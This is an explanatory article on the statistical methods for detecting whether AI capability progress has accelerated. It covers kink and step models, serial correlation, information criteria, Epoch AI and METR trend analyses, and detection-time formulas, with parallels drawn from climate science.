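The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron generalized the approach to several breaks. Their procedure finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals, first for one break, then for two, and so on, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough. It suits long economic series. With only twelve AI models, however, a rule that every segment must contain at least 15% of the data allows segments of two models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

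An analyst can use the ordinary threshold of 3.84, instead of the higher one needed after searching for a date, by choosing the date without looking at the scores and for a reason unrelated to them. For example, the date could be the day a developer gave its researchers a new coding agent. Repeating the test each time a new model appears raises the chance of a false alarm, even when the date is chosen this way.

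### A step or a change of slope

A kink model cannot represent a jump, so it fits a steeper slope instead. Suppose the invented developer has released eight models, each 3 points above the last. The next model gains 6 extra points, and later models improve at the old rate. Even without noise, a kink placed at the last old model gives a slope ratio of 2.0 after two new models. This false ratio falls to 1.4 after four new models and 1.04 after eight. A slope ratio fitted soon after a large jump is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in the rate.

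To separate the two, an analyst adds a term for the jump:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *s*·1(*t* > *c*) + *d*·max(0, *t* − *c*)

The term 1(*t* > *c*) is 0 up to the breakpoint and 1 after it, so *s* is the size of the step. The model has only a step if *d* is zero, and only a change of slope if *s* is zero. With both terms free, the line can jump and then climb at a new rate. dprkay fitted this pattern to METR's chart.

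In an invented example, the old trend predicted scores of 115, 118, 121 and 124, and the actual scores were 119, 123, 129 and 134. The table gives the sum of squared residuals for each model, with the old trend assumed to be known.

| Model | First three new scores | All four new scores |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 105 | 205 |
| Step only | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| Change of slope only | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

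An improvement in fit is significant if the reduction in this sum, divided by the variance of the noise, exceeds 3.84. The noise is typically 2 points, so its variance is 4. With three new scores, adding a change of slope to the step reduces the sum by 8.0, which gives a statistic of 2.0, so a pure step remains possible. With the fourth score the statistic rises to 5.5, which is enough to reject a pure step. Adding a step to the change of slope gives a statistic of only 0.4, so there is no need to include a step as well. A claim of faster progress depends on the comparison between the step-only model and the model with both terms, because it tests for a change of slope after allowing for a jump.

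Allowing for a step makes the estimated change in slope less precise. With eight old AI models, four new ones and noise of 2 points, the standard error of that change is 2.9 points a year in the kink model and 3.8 in the model that also allows a step. With only three new AI models, the standard errors are 3.7 and 5.8. With a single new one, a step and a change of slope fit equally well, and no test can distinguish them.

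In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) fitted separate lines before and after a break, which allows for both a jump and a change of slope. Their benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, by comparing how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same score. The measure doubled every 14 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards, a slope ratio of 4.7. If the earlier rate is taken as exact, the 95% interval for the recent doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, corresponds to ratios between 2.8 and about 8. A one-time jump at the break could not have produced the steeper slope, because the recent line is fitted only to models from the break onward.

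Some studies assume that no jump occurred. Hansen did so because he knew of no way to test the assumption when the location of the kink is unknown. Econometricians have since devised such tests, and one test rejected the assumption for the American debt data Hansen used.

### When neighbouring models share their errors

The calculations so far assume that each model's departure from the trend is independent of its neighbours'. But successive models from one developer often share a base model or a training method, and Epoch AI's and Anthropic's indices score them using many of the same benchmarks. If one model lies above the trend, the next probably does too, which is called serial correlation.

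Serial correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow because twelve related observations contain less information than twelve independent ones. A run of above-trend scores near the end of the series also pulls the fitted line towards them, so the remaining noise looks smaller than it is. For twelve evenly spaced models with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the true standard error of a slope is about 1.7 times the usual formula's value, so a nominal 5% test would raise false alarms about a quarter of the time. If both standard errors in the worked example were too small by this factor, the interval for the slope ratio would widen from 1.33–2.59 to about 1.1–3.3.

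Statisticians have several corrections for serial correlation, but they are unreliable for short series. One method estimates the correlation from the residuals and enlarges the standard errors to match. With twelve models, however, the estimated correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3, so an estimate of 0.2 is compatible with no correlation or a strong one. Bootstraps can also fail, even with more data. Hansen simulated series of 218 observations with a kink and found that ordinary 90% intervals for the slope after the kink contained the true value only about 81% of the time. His recommended bootstrap raised this to between 86% and 88%, and he attributed the remaining shortfall to serial correlation, which the bootstrap ignores.

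Another check is to fit the trend to groups of related models, for instance by averaging all versions built on one base model. This removes some of the shared error but leaves fewer data points.

### Alternatives to a significance test

Instead of testing the data against a constant rate, an analyst can ask which model predicts best or how probable each explanation is.

#### Information criteria

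Adding a parameter to a model never makes its best fit to the existing data worse. An information criterion therefore adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly the model fits. For *n* observations, *k* estimated parameters and a sum of squared residuals *RSS*, the two common versions are

AIC = *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates which statistical model would best predict new data from the same process. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates which is most probable if all were equally plausible beforehand. Under both, the preferred model is the one with the lower value. Neither criterion controls the false-alarm rate. BIC favors adding one parameter when the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds ln *n*, where *n* is the number of AI models in the series. With twelve AI models that threshold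 is 2.5, and it stays below the 3.84 of an ordinary 5% test until the series contains 47.

The criteria can also disagree sharply on short series. A straight line has three parameters, counting the noise level, and a line with a kink at an estimated date has five. The table shows how much the kink must reduce the sum of squared residuals for the kinked line to score better on each criterion.

| Criterion | 12 models | 20 models |
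|---|---|---|
| AIC | 28% | 18% |
| BIC | 34% | 26% |
| AIC with its standard small-sample correction | 60% | 29% |

With twelve models, if adding a kink to a straight trend line halves the sum of squared residuals, the kinked line scores better than the straight one on two of the three criteria and worse on the third. An analyst who reports only one criterion can therefore determine the conclusion by choosing which one to report.

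#### Out-of-sample prediction

Cross-validation hides some of the data, fits each curve to the rest and measures how well the curve predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI used a version that resembles forecasting. It fitted each of its eight curves to the earliest models, predicted all the later ones, then added one more model to the fitting set and repeated this. Before comparing the curves, it chose the prediction error over the following six months as its main measure, so it could not pick a forecasting period that favoured one of them.

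This method tests a curve on data that was not used to fit it. It also shows the weakness of judging a curve by fit alone. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does this because so few models exist. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and measures the error on the same data. Its curve levels off in the near future while METR's keeps climbing, and a good fit to past models cannot show which forecast is right.

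With ten to twenty models, however, cross-validation can test a recent change on only a few predictions. Suppose a series has twelve models and the rate changes after the eighth. Only the rounds fitted to the first ten or eleven models include more than one model from the new period, and they leave at most two models to predict. A straight line may also predict better than a line with a kink even when the rate has changed, because the new slope is so poorly estimated. Better predictions from the straight line are therefore weak evidence that the rate is constant.

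A single unusual AI model can also determine how the curves rank. Epoch AI checked for this by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in its daily series. It kept a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

#### Bayesian change-point models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each breakpoint, slope and noise level is before the data arrive. It then combines the prior with the data to give a probability for every combination of these values. These give the probability that the rate has changed at all, that the ratio exceeds 2 or that the break came before a given month. The analysis averages over possible break dates instead of picking the best one, so the results include the uncertainty about the date. The same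 model can include a step and serial correlation.

With a short series, the prior can determine the conclusion. A rough calculation based on BIC shows this for the invented scores. The step-only and slope-only models have the same number of parameters, so BIC compares them on fit alone. After three new AI models, the data favour a change of slope over a step by about 2.3 to 1, and after four by about 13 to 1. If the analyst believed beforehand that steps were three times as common as lasting changes of slope, the odds would slightly favour a step after three models and favour a change of slope by about 4 to 1 after four.

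## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI progress very probably sped up around 2024. The public data suggest that it became 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, but the date of the change is uncertain by more than a year, and the data do not isolate a single cause.

### A bend in the capabilities index

Epoch AI recalculated its index for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. It fitted a broken line to their scores, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. To get confidence intervals, it drew new samples from the full set of models, picked out the record-setters in each sample and repeated the fit.

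| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds the ratio of 1.85 to "a 90% acceleration". The 90% confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no change in the rate. The more usual 95% interval would also exclude it, running from roughly 1.2 to 3.4.

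The broken line also scores better than a straight one on both information criteria, by 5.2 on the AIC and 3.4 on the BIC. These margins are modest for 17 observations, and the standard small-sample correction reduces the AIC margin to 1.6. Davies's method, which accounts for the search over dates, can be applied to the same figures. It gives a rough probability of 4% that evenly spaced scores on a straight trend with independent noise would produce an improvement this large. The break therefore only just passes a 5% significance test, and serial correlation between models would weaken the result.

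In 2,000 resampled sets of record-setters, the broken line had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. These shares are not probabilities that the rate changed. A resampled set contains some models more than once, and the duplicates favour the broken line because it is more flexible.

Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, and four of those six came out before April 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with the scores of models from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover them. It reports that its conclusions hold without these models, but excluding them leaves at most three record-setters before the break.

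The date also depends on a flat stretch in 2023. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March of that year, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 126.6. GPT-4's range runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the flat stretch could be due to an error in its score. Epoch AI's bootstrap resamples models but keeps their scores fixed, so its intervals leave out this source of error.

### Which curve predicts later models best?

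The first analysis compared only a straight line and a line with one change in slope, so it could not show whether progress changed pace once or sped up gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index described earlier, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

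| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Differs between the two groups |
| Broken line | At most one bend, chosen by BIC | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
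| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Rises at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI ranked the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which measures how well each curve forecasts later AI models from earlier ones. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024. If progress has sped up, a straight line forecasts poorly because its slope is too shallow for the later models.

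The leave-one-out check has no known false-alarm rate. It removes one model at a time and counts a curve among the best if it beats the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, one trial is enough. But removing one model changes the data much less than drawing a new sample would, so the check may count too few curves among the best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Unlike the smooth curves, the split uses information about which of the later releases are reasoning models. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study supports a speed-up more firmly than a sudden change in 2024.

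The three results are not independent evidence of a speed-up, because the measures cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately trained models for them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

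On WeirdML V2, a straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, in which models have no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The series also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose it had five models in that year and eight in the following 15 months, with noise of 2 points. A test with a known break date would then detect a rise from 8 to 15 points a year only about 63% of the time. The lack of a visible speed-up on WeirdML V2 is therefore weak evidence that progress there was steady.

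### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons seem to show a larger change. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both the original and enlarged task suites.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Doublings a year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
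| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

The three periods overlap, so models from 2024 and 2025 count towards every row. The first row therefore mixes the earlier rate with the recent one, and dividing 4.1 by 1.9 to conclude that progress became 2.2 times as fast understates any speed-up. If the rate changed at the start of 2024 and METR's models were evenly spaced from 2019 to 2025, the slope for the whole period would be a weighted average of about 80% old rate and 20% new rate. The old rate would then be 1.3 doublings a year, and the new rate would be 3.2 times as fast.

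Comparing overlapping periods can also suggest a change when none has occurred. Even at a constant rate, noise would give each starting date a different doubling time, and the estimate for the shortest period would usually vary the most. METR gives no interval for its estimate since 2024. For the original suite, its intervals for the doubling time are 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 129 to 211 days since 2023. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the rate changed, because the two estimates share most of their recent models and therefore many of their errors. A test would need to fit the earlier and later slopes together and estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

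The size of the apparent speed-up also depends on which tasks are used. The rate since 2024 was 1.8 times the rate since 2019 on the original suite and 2.2 times on the enlarged suite. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the method's main developers reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

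Fits that do separate the two periods give mixed results. Epoch AI fitted a broken line to METR's earlier data and found a speed-up of only 40%, with the break in October 2024. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four smooth curves, including one with a constant growth rate, fitted the results from METR's enlarged suite about equally well. A bend became visible only when he added older models from the original suite. He did not fit a broken line because the calculation would have taken too long.

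Korenblit, a data science student, fitted that broken line in a LessWrong comment and allowed for errors in the human task times. The break fell in early 2024. The slope rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14, but the ratio is hard to interpret because the earlier slope is so close to zero. The broken line received 64% of the weight in a forecast that combined it with the straight line, and Korenblit described the result as "a lean, not a clear win". Such weights are chosen to make the forecast as accurate as possible, so 64% is not the probability that the broken line is right.

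### An S-curve instead

None of the smooth curves in Epoch AI's comparison could slow down. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania proposed one that does. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

*h* = *γ*σ(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

Here *h* is the horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The curve steepens until its inflection point and then levels off. In the best fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

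The fit minimizes errors in minutes rather than in doublings, so it gives great weight to the few longest horizons, and a tenfold error for an early model makes almost no difference. This helps give the S-curve a much lower squared error than the exponential curve that METR fitted to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The growth rate of a single S-curve, measured in doublings a year, can only fall, so the curve cannot reproduce a speed-up in 2024.

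Their more detailed model can produce a speed-up because it multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying AI model and one for reasoning. When reasoning arrives, its curve raises the total while the first curve is flattening. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying AI model and June 2026 for reasoning. If this model is right, the rapid gains since 2024 are real but will fade unless developers find another advance of similar size.

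Later measurements contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit places in June 2025. METR estimated horizons of about 91 minutes for o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. The longest horizon in the fitted data was about 160 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the lower bound of its confidence interval was 110 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lower bound is 8.5 hours, about two and a half times the implied ceiling. The change of task suite cannot explain the gap, since it raised METR's published estimates for recent models by at most 55%.

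The two-part model also appears to have predicted too little progress. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run trend until July 2026. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score every seven months gives only about four and a half hours by April 2026. Todd's spring 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the faster trend at 50% success and on it or slightly below at 80%. These results show no sign of the slowdown that the single S-curve predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the forecast first in a list of failed predictions that growth was about to level off.

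The failure of these forecasts does not rule out a later plateau. An S-curve looks much like exponential growth before its inflection point, and METR points out that small differences in the data can then produce wildly different ceilings. A new fit could place the inflection point later. Ge and colleagues said they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not offering a rigorous forecast. Their criticism still applies to forecasts several years ahead.

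### Do reasoning models explain the change?

Reasoning models fit the size of the speed-up better than its date. Epoch AI's best estimate for the break is five months before o1-preview, and even the end of its 90% interval falls more than three weeks before that release. However, the fitted line is continuous, so if reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope, the line would have to steepen before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of 3 points would make the break appear 3/7 of a year, or about five months, too early, so a change in September 2024 could look like a break in April.

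Other models also improved quickly in the middle of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 134.1 in October, up from 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April, a rate of about 13 points a year. But Claude's score was only 8.3 points above GPT-4's from March 2023, a rate of about 5 points a year. The 2024 gains could have been a recovery from the flat stretch in 2023 rather than the start of a faster trend.

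Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of time. Every model that set an ECI record from o1 in December 2024 to the end of 2025 was a reasoning model, so among record-setters, a trend line for reasoning models is almost the same as one for recent models. Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from about the same date is a better test. If the best score had kept rising at 8 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo, it would have reached about 133 by December 2024 and 134 by February 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 137.2 in February, and its range of 131.4 to 139.3 includes the old trend.

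This comparison suggests that reasoning models account for much of the speed-up, though two models are too few to establish how much. It also does not show which part of the new approach mattered. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more computing power on each answer and trained models to write out their reasoning.

AI assistance with research is a less likely cause of the 2024 change. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the speed-up began at least 18 months before coding assistants noticeably helped researchers at AI companies, although he relies on anecdotes to date when that help began. He suspects that developers were rapidly expanding expensive training methods from a very low starting point, which they could not continue indefinitely. Even a temporary speed-up would leave models further ahead. According to *METR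 time horizons now 10x/year*, time horizons that double every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven months, end up about ten times as long.

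## How long must progress be watched before a speed-up can be detected?

When Epoch AI analysed the speed-up of 2024, it had about twenty months of scores from after the likely break. Someone who suspects that progress sped up this spring has only a few new models to go on. The detection time is how long a test needs after a real change to detect it with stated error rates. For a single developer that releases a model every two months, detecting a doubling in the rate of progress takes about five months under ideal conditions and closer to a year under realistic ones.

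### A formula for the detection time

In the simplest case, the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly, and the noise in each score is independent. If the rate rises by *δ* points a year, a model released *τ* years after the change should score *δτ* points above the old trend. Dividing the observed gap by *τ* gives an estimate of *δ* with a standard error of *σ*/*τ*, where *σ* is the typical size of the noise. The estimate from a model released a year after the change is therefore twice as precise as the estimate from one released after six months.

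Least squares combines the estimates by giving each a weight proportional to *τ*², and the variance of the combined estimate is *σ*²/Σ*τ*². If *m* models a year come out at even intervals for *T* years, the sum is about *mT*³/3, so

variance of *δ* ≈ 3*σ*²/(*mT*³)

A two-sided 5% test reports a change when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true value of *δ* must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or *z* = 2.8 in total. Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *T* gives the detection time:

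*T* = (3*z*²*σ*²/(*mδ*²))^(1/3)

With a baseline of 14 points a year, noise of 2 points and six models a year, the formula gives 5.2 months to detect a doubling, which adds 14 points a year. A rise to 1.3 times the old rate adds only 4.2 points a year and takes 11.5 months to detect.

Showing that progress is more than twice as fast can take just as long as detecting a small speed-up. If the true ratio is 2.3, the new rate exceeds double the old one by 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 points a year, the same gap as for the small speed-up, so the test again takes 11.5 months.

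The formula is rough when *T* covers only two or three models, because each new model then raises power by a large jump. In the example, a test for a doubling has 74% power after the second new model, at four months, and 99% after the third, at six months. No model comes out at 5.2 months, so the analyst waits for the third.

Noise affects detection time only through its ratio to the old rate of progress. At 14 points a year, noise of 2 points equals 1.7 months of progress, and any measure whose noise also equals 1.7 months of progress would give the same detection time, whatever its units. Because of the cube root, halving the detection time requires either eight times as many models or about a third of the noise.

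#### When the simple assumptions fail

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Months to detect a doubling | Months to detect a 1.3-fold rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| The analyst has to search for the date of the change | 5.9 | 13 |
| The baseline comes from only two years of models | 6.6 | 22 |
| Neighbouring models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 7.5 | 17 |
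| There may also have been a step of unknown size | 8.2 | 18 |

The first of these changes raises the critical value from 3.84 to 6.4, the value Davies's method gives for a kink. A correlation of 0.5 in the errors triples the variance of the slope in a long series, which multiplies the detection time by the cube root of 3. This long-series result overstates the effect on very short series. With only three new models, the power to detect a doubling at six months is still about 92%. A possible step quadruples the variance, because the analyst can no longer assume that the new line starts where the old one ended. With both a possible step and correlated errors, a doubling takes about a year to detect.

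An uncertain baseline does the most damage to the detection of small changes. If the baseline period lasted *L* years, with the same noise and number of models a year, the detection time follows from

1/*T* = 1/*T*₀ − 1/*L*

where *T*₀ is the detection time with a known baseline. With a one-year baseline, a doubling takes 9 months to detect and a 1.3-fold rate takes 25 years. If the baseline period is shorter than *T*₀, no amount of waiting is enough, because the new slope eventually becomes precise but the old one never does.

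A fixed observation period, such as one a company policy might set, therefore limits how small a speed-up anyone can confirm. A rate that keeps rising generally takes even longer to detect, because the curve departs only slowly from a straight line.

### A simulation with invented models and benchmarks

The formula takes the index scores as given. Ho and colleagues simulated the whole process, including the estimation of the index, to find out how soon a doubling in the rate of progress could be detected. In a typical run, they created 600 simulated models with random release dates over ten years. Capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and then at twice that rate. The noise was 0.05 units, about one month of progress at the 0.55 units a year they had measured for real frontier models.

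They also created 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. Each model took a random quarter of them, and Ho and colleagues discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They estimated every model's capability from the remaining scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, letting the computer choose the date of the bend. If the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold, they counted the run as a detection.

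With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. This roughly agrees with the formula, which gives just under two months for 60 models a year and the same noise. But 60 models a year is the output of a whole industry. By the cube-root rule, a developer releasing six a year would have to wait 2.2 times as long, even if its scores were no noisier.

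Ho and colleagues varied the conditions to see which mattered most. The table compares their results with what the formula predicts.

| Change in conditions | Detection time in the simulation | Detection time by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much noise | 4.1 times as long | 4.0 times as long |
| A quarter of models speed up, not all | About 1.4 times as long | 1.6 times as long |
| The rate rises eightfold, not twofold | Almost unchanged | About a quarter as long |

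Noise had by far the largest effect, almost exactly as large as the formula predicts. The share of models that sped up had the second-largest effect. The method detected an acceleration 27% sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The difference is modest because the faster-improving models soon make up most of the frontier. The formula's figure in that row is calculated as if the analyst ignored the three quarters of models that did not speed up.

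The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference. This may be because the detection rule compares the slope ratio with a threshold without accounting for the ratio's standard error. An appendix lists different conditions, including speed-ups of 2.5 and 5 times and a case in which only 10% of models speed up, so it is unclear exactly which runs produced the reported averages.

The quick detection came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no speed-up, the method detected one 38% of the time on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that one in five suspected speed-ups is real and that the method detects every real one. Then 40% of its alarms would be correct with a 38% false-alarm rate, compared with 83% with a 5% rate.

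A fixed threshold can also miss real changes. If the true ratio equals the threshold of 2, the estimated ratio falls below it about half the time, however long the record is. On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

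### What climate scientists learned about waiting

Climate scientists have worked on detection times for decades. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived the number of years of monthly measurements needed to detect a steady trend in quantities such as ozone or ultraviolet radiation:

*n* = [(3.3*σ*/|*ω*|) · √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*))]^(2/3)

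Here *ω* is the trend per year, *σ* is the size of the monthly noise and *φ* is the correlation between neighbouring months. The constant is 3.3 instead of 2.8 because they required 90% power and rounded 1.96 up to 2. Detection time depends on noise and trend size through the same two-thirds power as in the formula for a speed-up. For a trend of 5% a decade and monthly noise of 10%, detection takes 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if their correlation is 0.5. Ignoring that correlation would therefore make the estimate about seven years too short.

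The correlation is hard to estimate, so a planned detection time is uncertain too. For an ozone record at Tateno, the formula gave a detection time of about 14 years. If the correlation had been estimated from only two years of data, the 95% interval for the detection time would have been 9 to 20 years.

Weatherhead and colleagues also studied jumps that occur when a station replaces an instrument. If the jump comes halfway through the record and its size is unknown, detecting a trend takes up to 1.59 times as long. For a trend of 1% a year in typical ultraviolet data, the time needed rises from 11.9 years to 18.9. Running the old and new instruments side by side avoids much of this delay. In one ten-year example, an unmeasured jump raised the standard error of the trend by 80%, but good comparison data reduced the increase to 20%. AI researchers can similarly run the same models on the old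 and new benchmarks whenever an index changes, as METR did when it enlarged its task suite.

#### Has global warming sped up?

The closest parallel to the AI debate is the dispute over whether global warming has accelerated since the 1970s. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records that ended in 2023. In the British HadCRUT record, the largest apparent change since 1970 came in 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53%, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. This increase was only 1.5 times its standard error. To be statistically significant, it had to be 3.1 times its standard error, rather than the 2.0 required for a date fixed in advance, because the researchers had searched for the date.

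To pass that test, the warming rate after 2012 would have had to reach 0.039°C a year, more than double the earlier rate. The yearly noise in the HadCRUT temperature record is about 0.1°C, or five years of warming at the earlier rate. In the AI example, the noise equals less than two months of progress. With the HadCRUT noise, the formula for a speed-up gives almost nine years to detect a doubling of the warming rate, even if the earlier trend is known exactly.

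Beaulieu and colleagues also calculated how the smallest detectable increase shrinks as the record grows. A rate increase in 2010 would have to be 84% for a test in 2024 to detect it, 58% for a test in 2030 and 39% for a test in 2040. Reliable detection would require larger increases, because a true increase of exactly the calculated size would pass the test only about half the time. They stressed that a smaller change might already have happened. When they fitted a discontinuous model and ignored the correlation between years, they found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012, but the model's assumptions did not hold.

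In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion with the same changepoint test in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. The test still did not detect an acceleration in the raw temperatures, even with 2024 added. After they subtracted the estimated monthly effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, it detected an acceleration in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence in all five records they used. Without 2023 and 2024, only two of the five records reached 95% confidence.

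They could do this because instruments measure each of the three influences separately from air temperature. Pacific Ocean temperatures track El Niño, the haziness of the upper atmosphere tracks eruptions, and sunspot counts track solar activity. They could therefore remove this noise without using the warming trend to identify it. Foster and Rahmstorf also let the underlying temperature follow a smooth curve while they estimated the three effects, so they did not build a constant rate or a break into the adjustment.

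The adjustment also adds uncertainty. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests treat the correction as exact. Some natural variation remains in the adjusted temperatures, and Foster and Rahmstorf concede that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. In the climate models Lenssen examined, the average trend rose from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, but the ranges for the two periods overlapped, so a real acceleration of that size could easily go undetected in a single 13-year record. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, remained less sure than others that warming had sped up, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

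Another way to reduce the noise is to choose a measure that fluctuates less. Satellite and ocean measurements of the Earth's heating rate vary less from year to year than surface temperatures do. In a reply to Beaulieu and colleagues published by the Science Media Centre, a scientist argued that these measurements already show a steady increase in the heating rate.

#### Removing known noise from AI scores

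Some of the variation in AI scores also has identifiable causes. A small, cheap model normally scores below a large one released the same month, and any given model scores higher when it can use more computing power per answer. Developers also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Testing more Claude models on coding and fewer on images would therefore raise their index scores even if the models had not improved. The simplest remedy is to compare models of the same size class on the same benchmarks under the same conditions.

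Statistical adjustment is riskier for AI progress than in climate science. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated their three effects from 75 years of monthly data, or about 900 observations, while an AI developer may have a dozen models. Trying several adjustments and keeping the most striking result also creates the same kind of false alarm as searching for the best breakpoint.

Some causes of variation are also part of progress. For example, if developers have learned to make good use of more computing power per answer, adjusting for that power removes part of the speed-up. The test then shows only whether models improved faster at a fixed amount of computing.

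### What shortens the wait?

#### Unreleased models

Including a developer's unreleased models shortens the wait most, because they extend the record to the present. People limited to public models must also wait out the delay between the end of training and release. If a doubling in the pace of progress takes five months to detect and models are released three months after training ends, outsiders learn of it after eight months.

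In the formula, a model's weight grows with the square of the time since the change. Suppose a developer has released four models, 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after the suspected break, and has three unreleased ones finished after 9, 11 and 12 months. The unreleased models carry almost three times as much information about the new slope as the public ones. Adding them reduces the standard error from 2.2 points a year to 1.1. If the analyst also allows for a step, the standard error falls from 5.4 to 2.7.

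METR's study of Anthropic included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which the company had shared, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish reported by ETV Bharat. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference between the two estimates is small. The main benefit of the additional data is a longer record, which helps distinguish a lasting change of slope from a one-time jump.

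Mixing released and unreleased models can also create a false speed-up. If the analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, the internal models appear too early on the chart. If releases lag the end of training by two months and progress has not sped up, the three unreleased models in the example would lie 2.3 points above the old trend, and the fitted slope ratio would be 1.14. Dating every model by the end of its training avoids this error.

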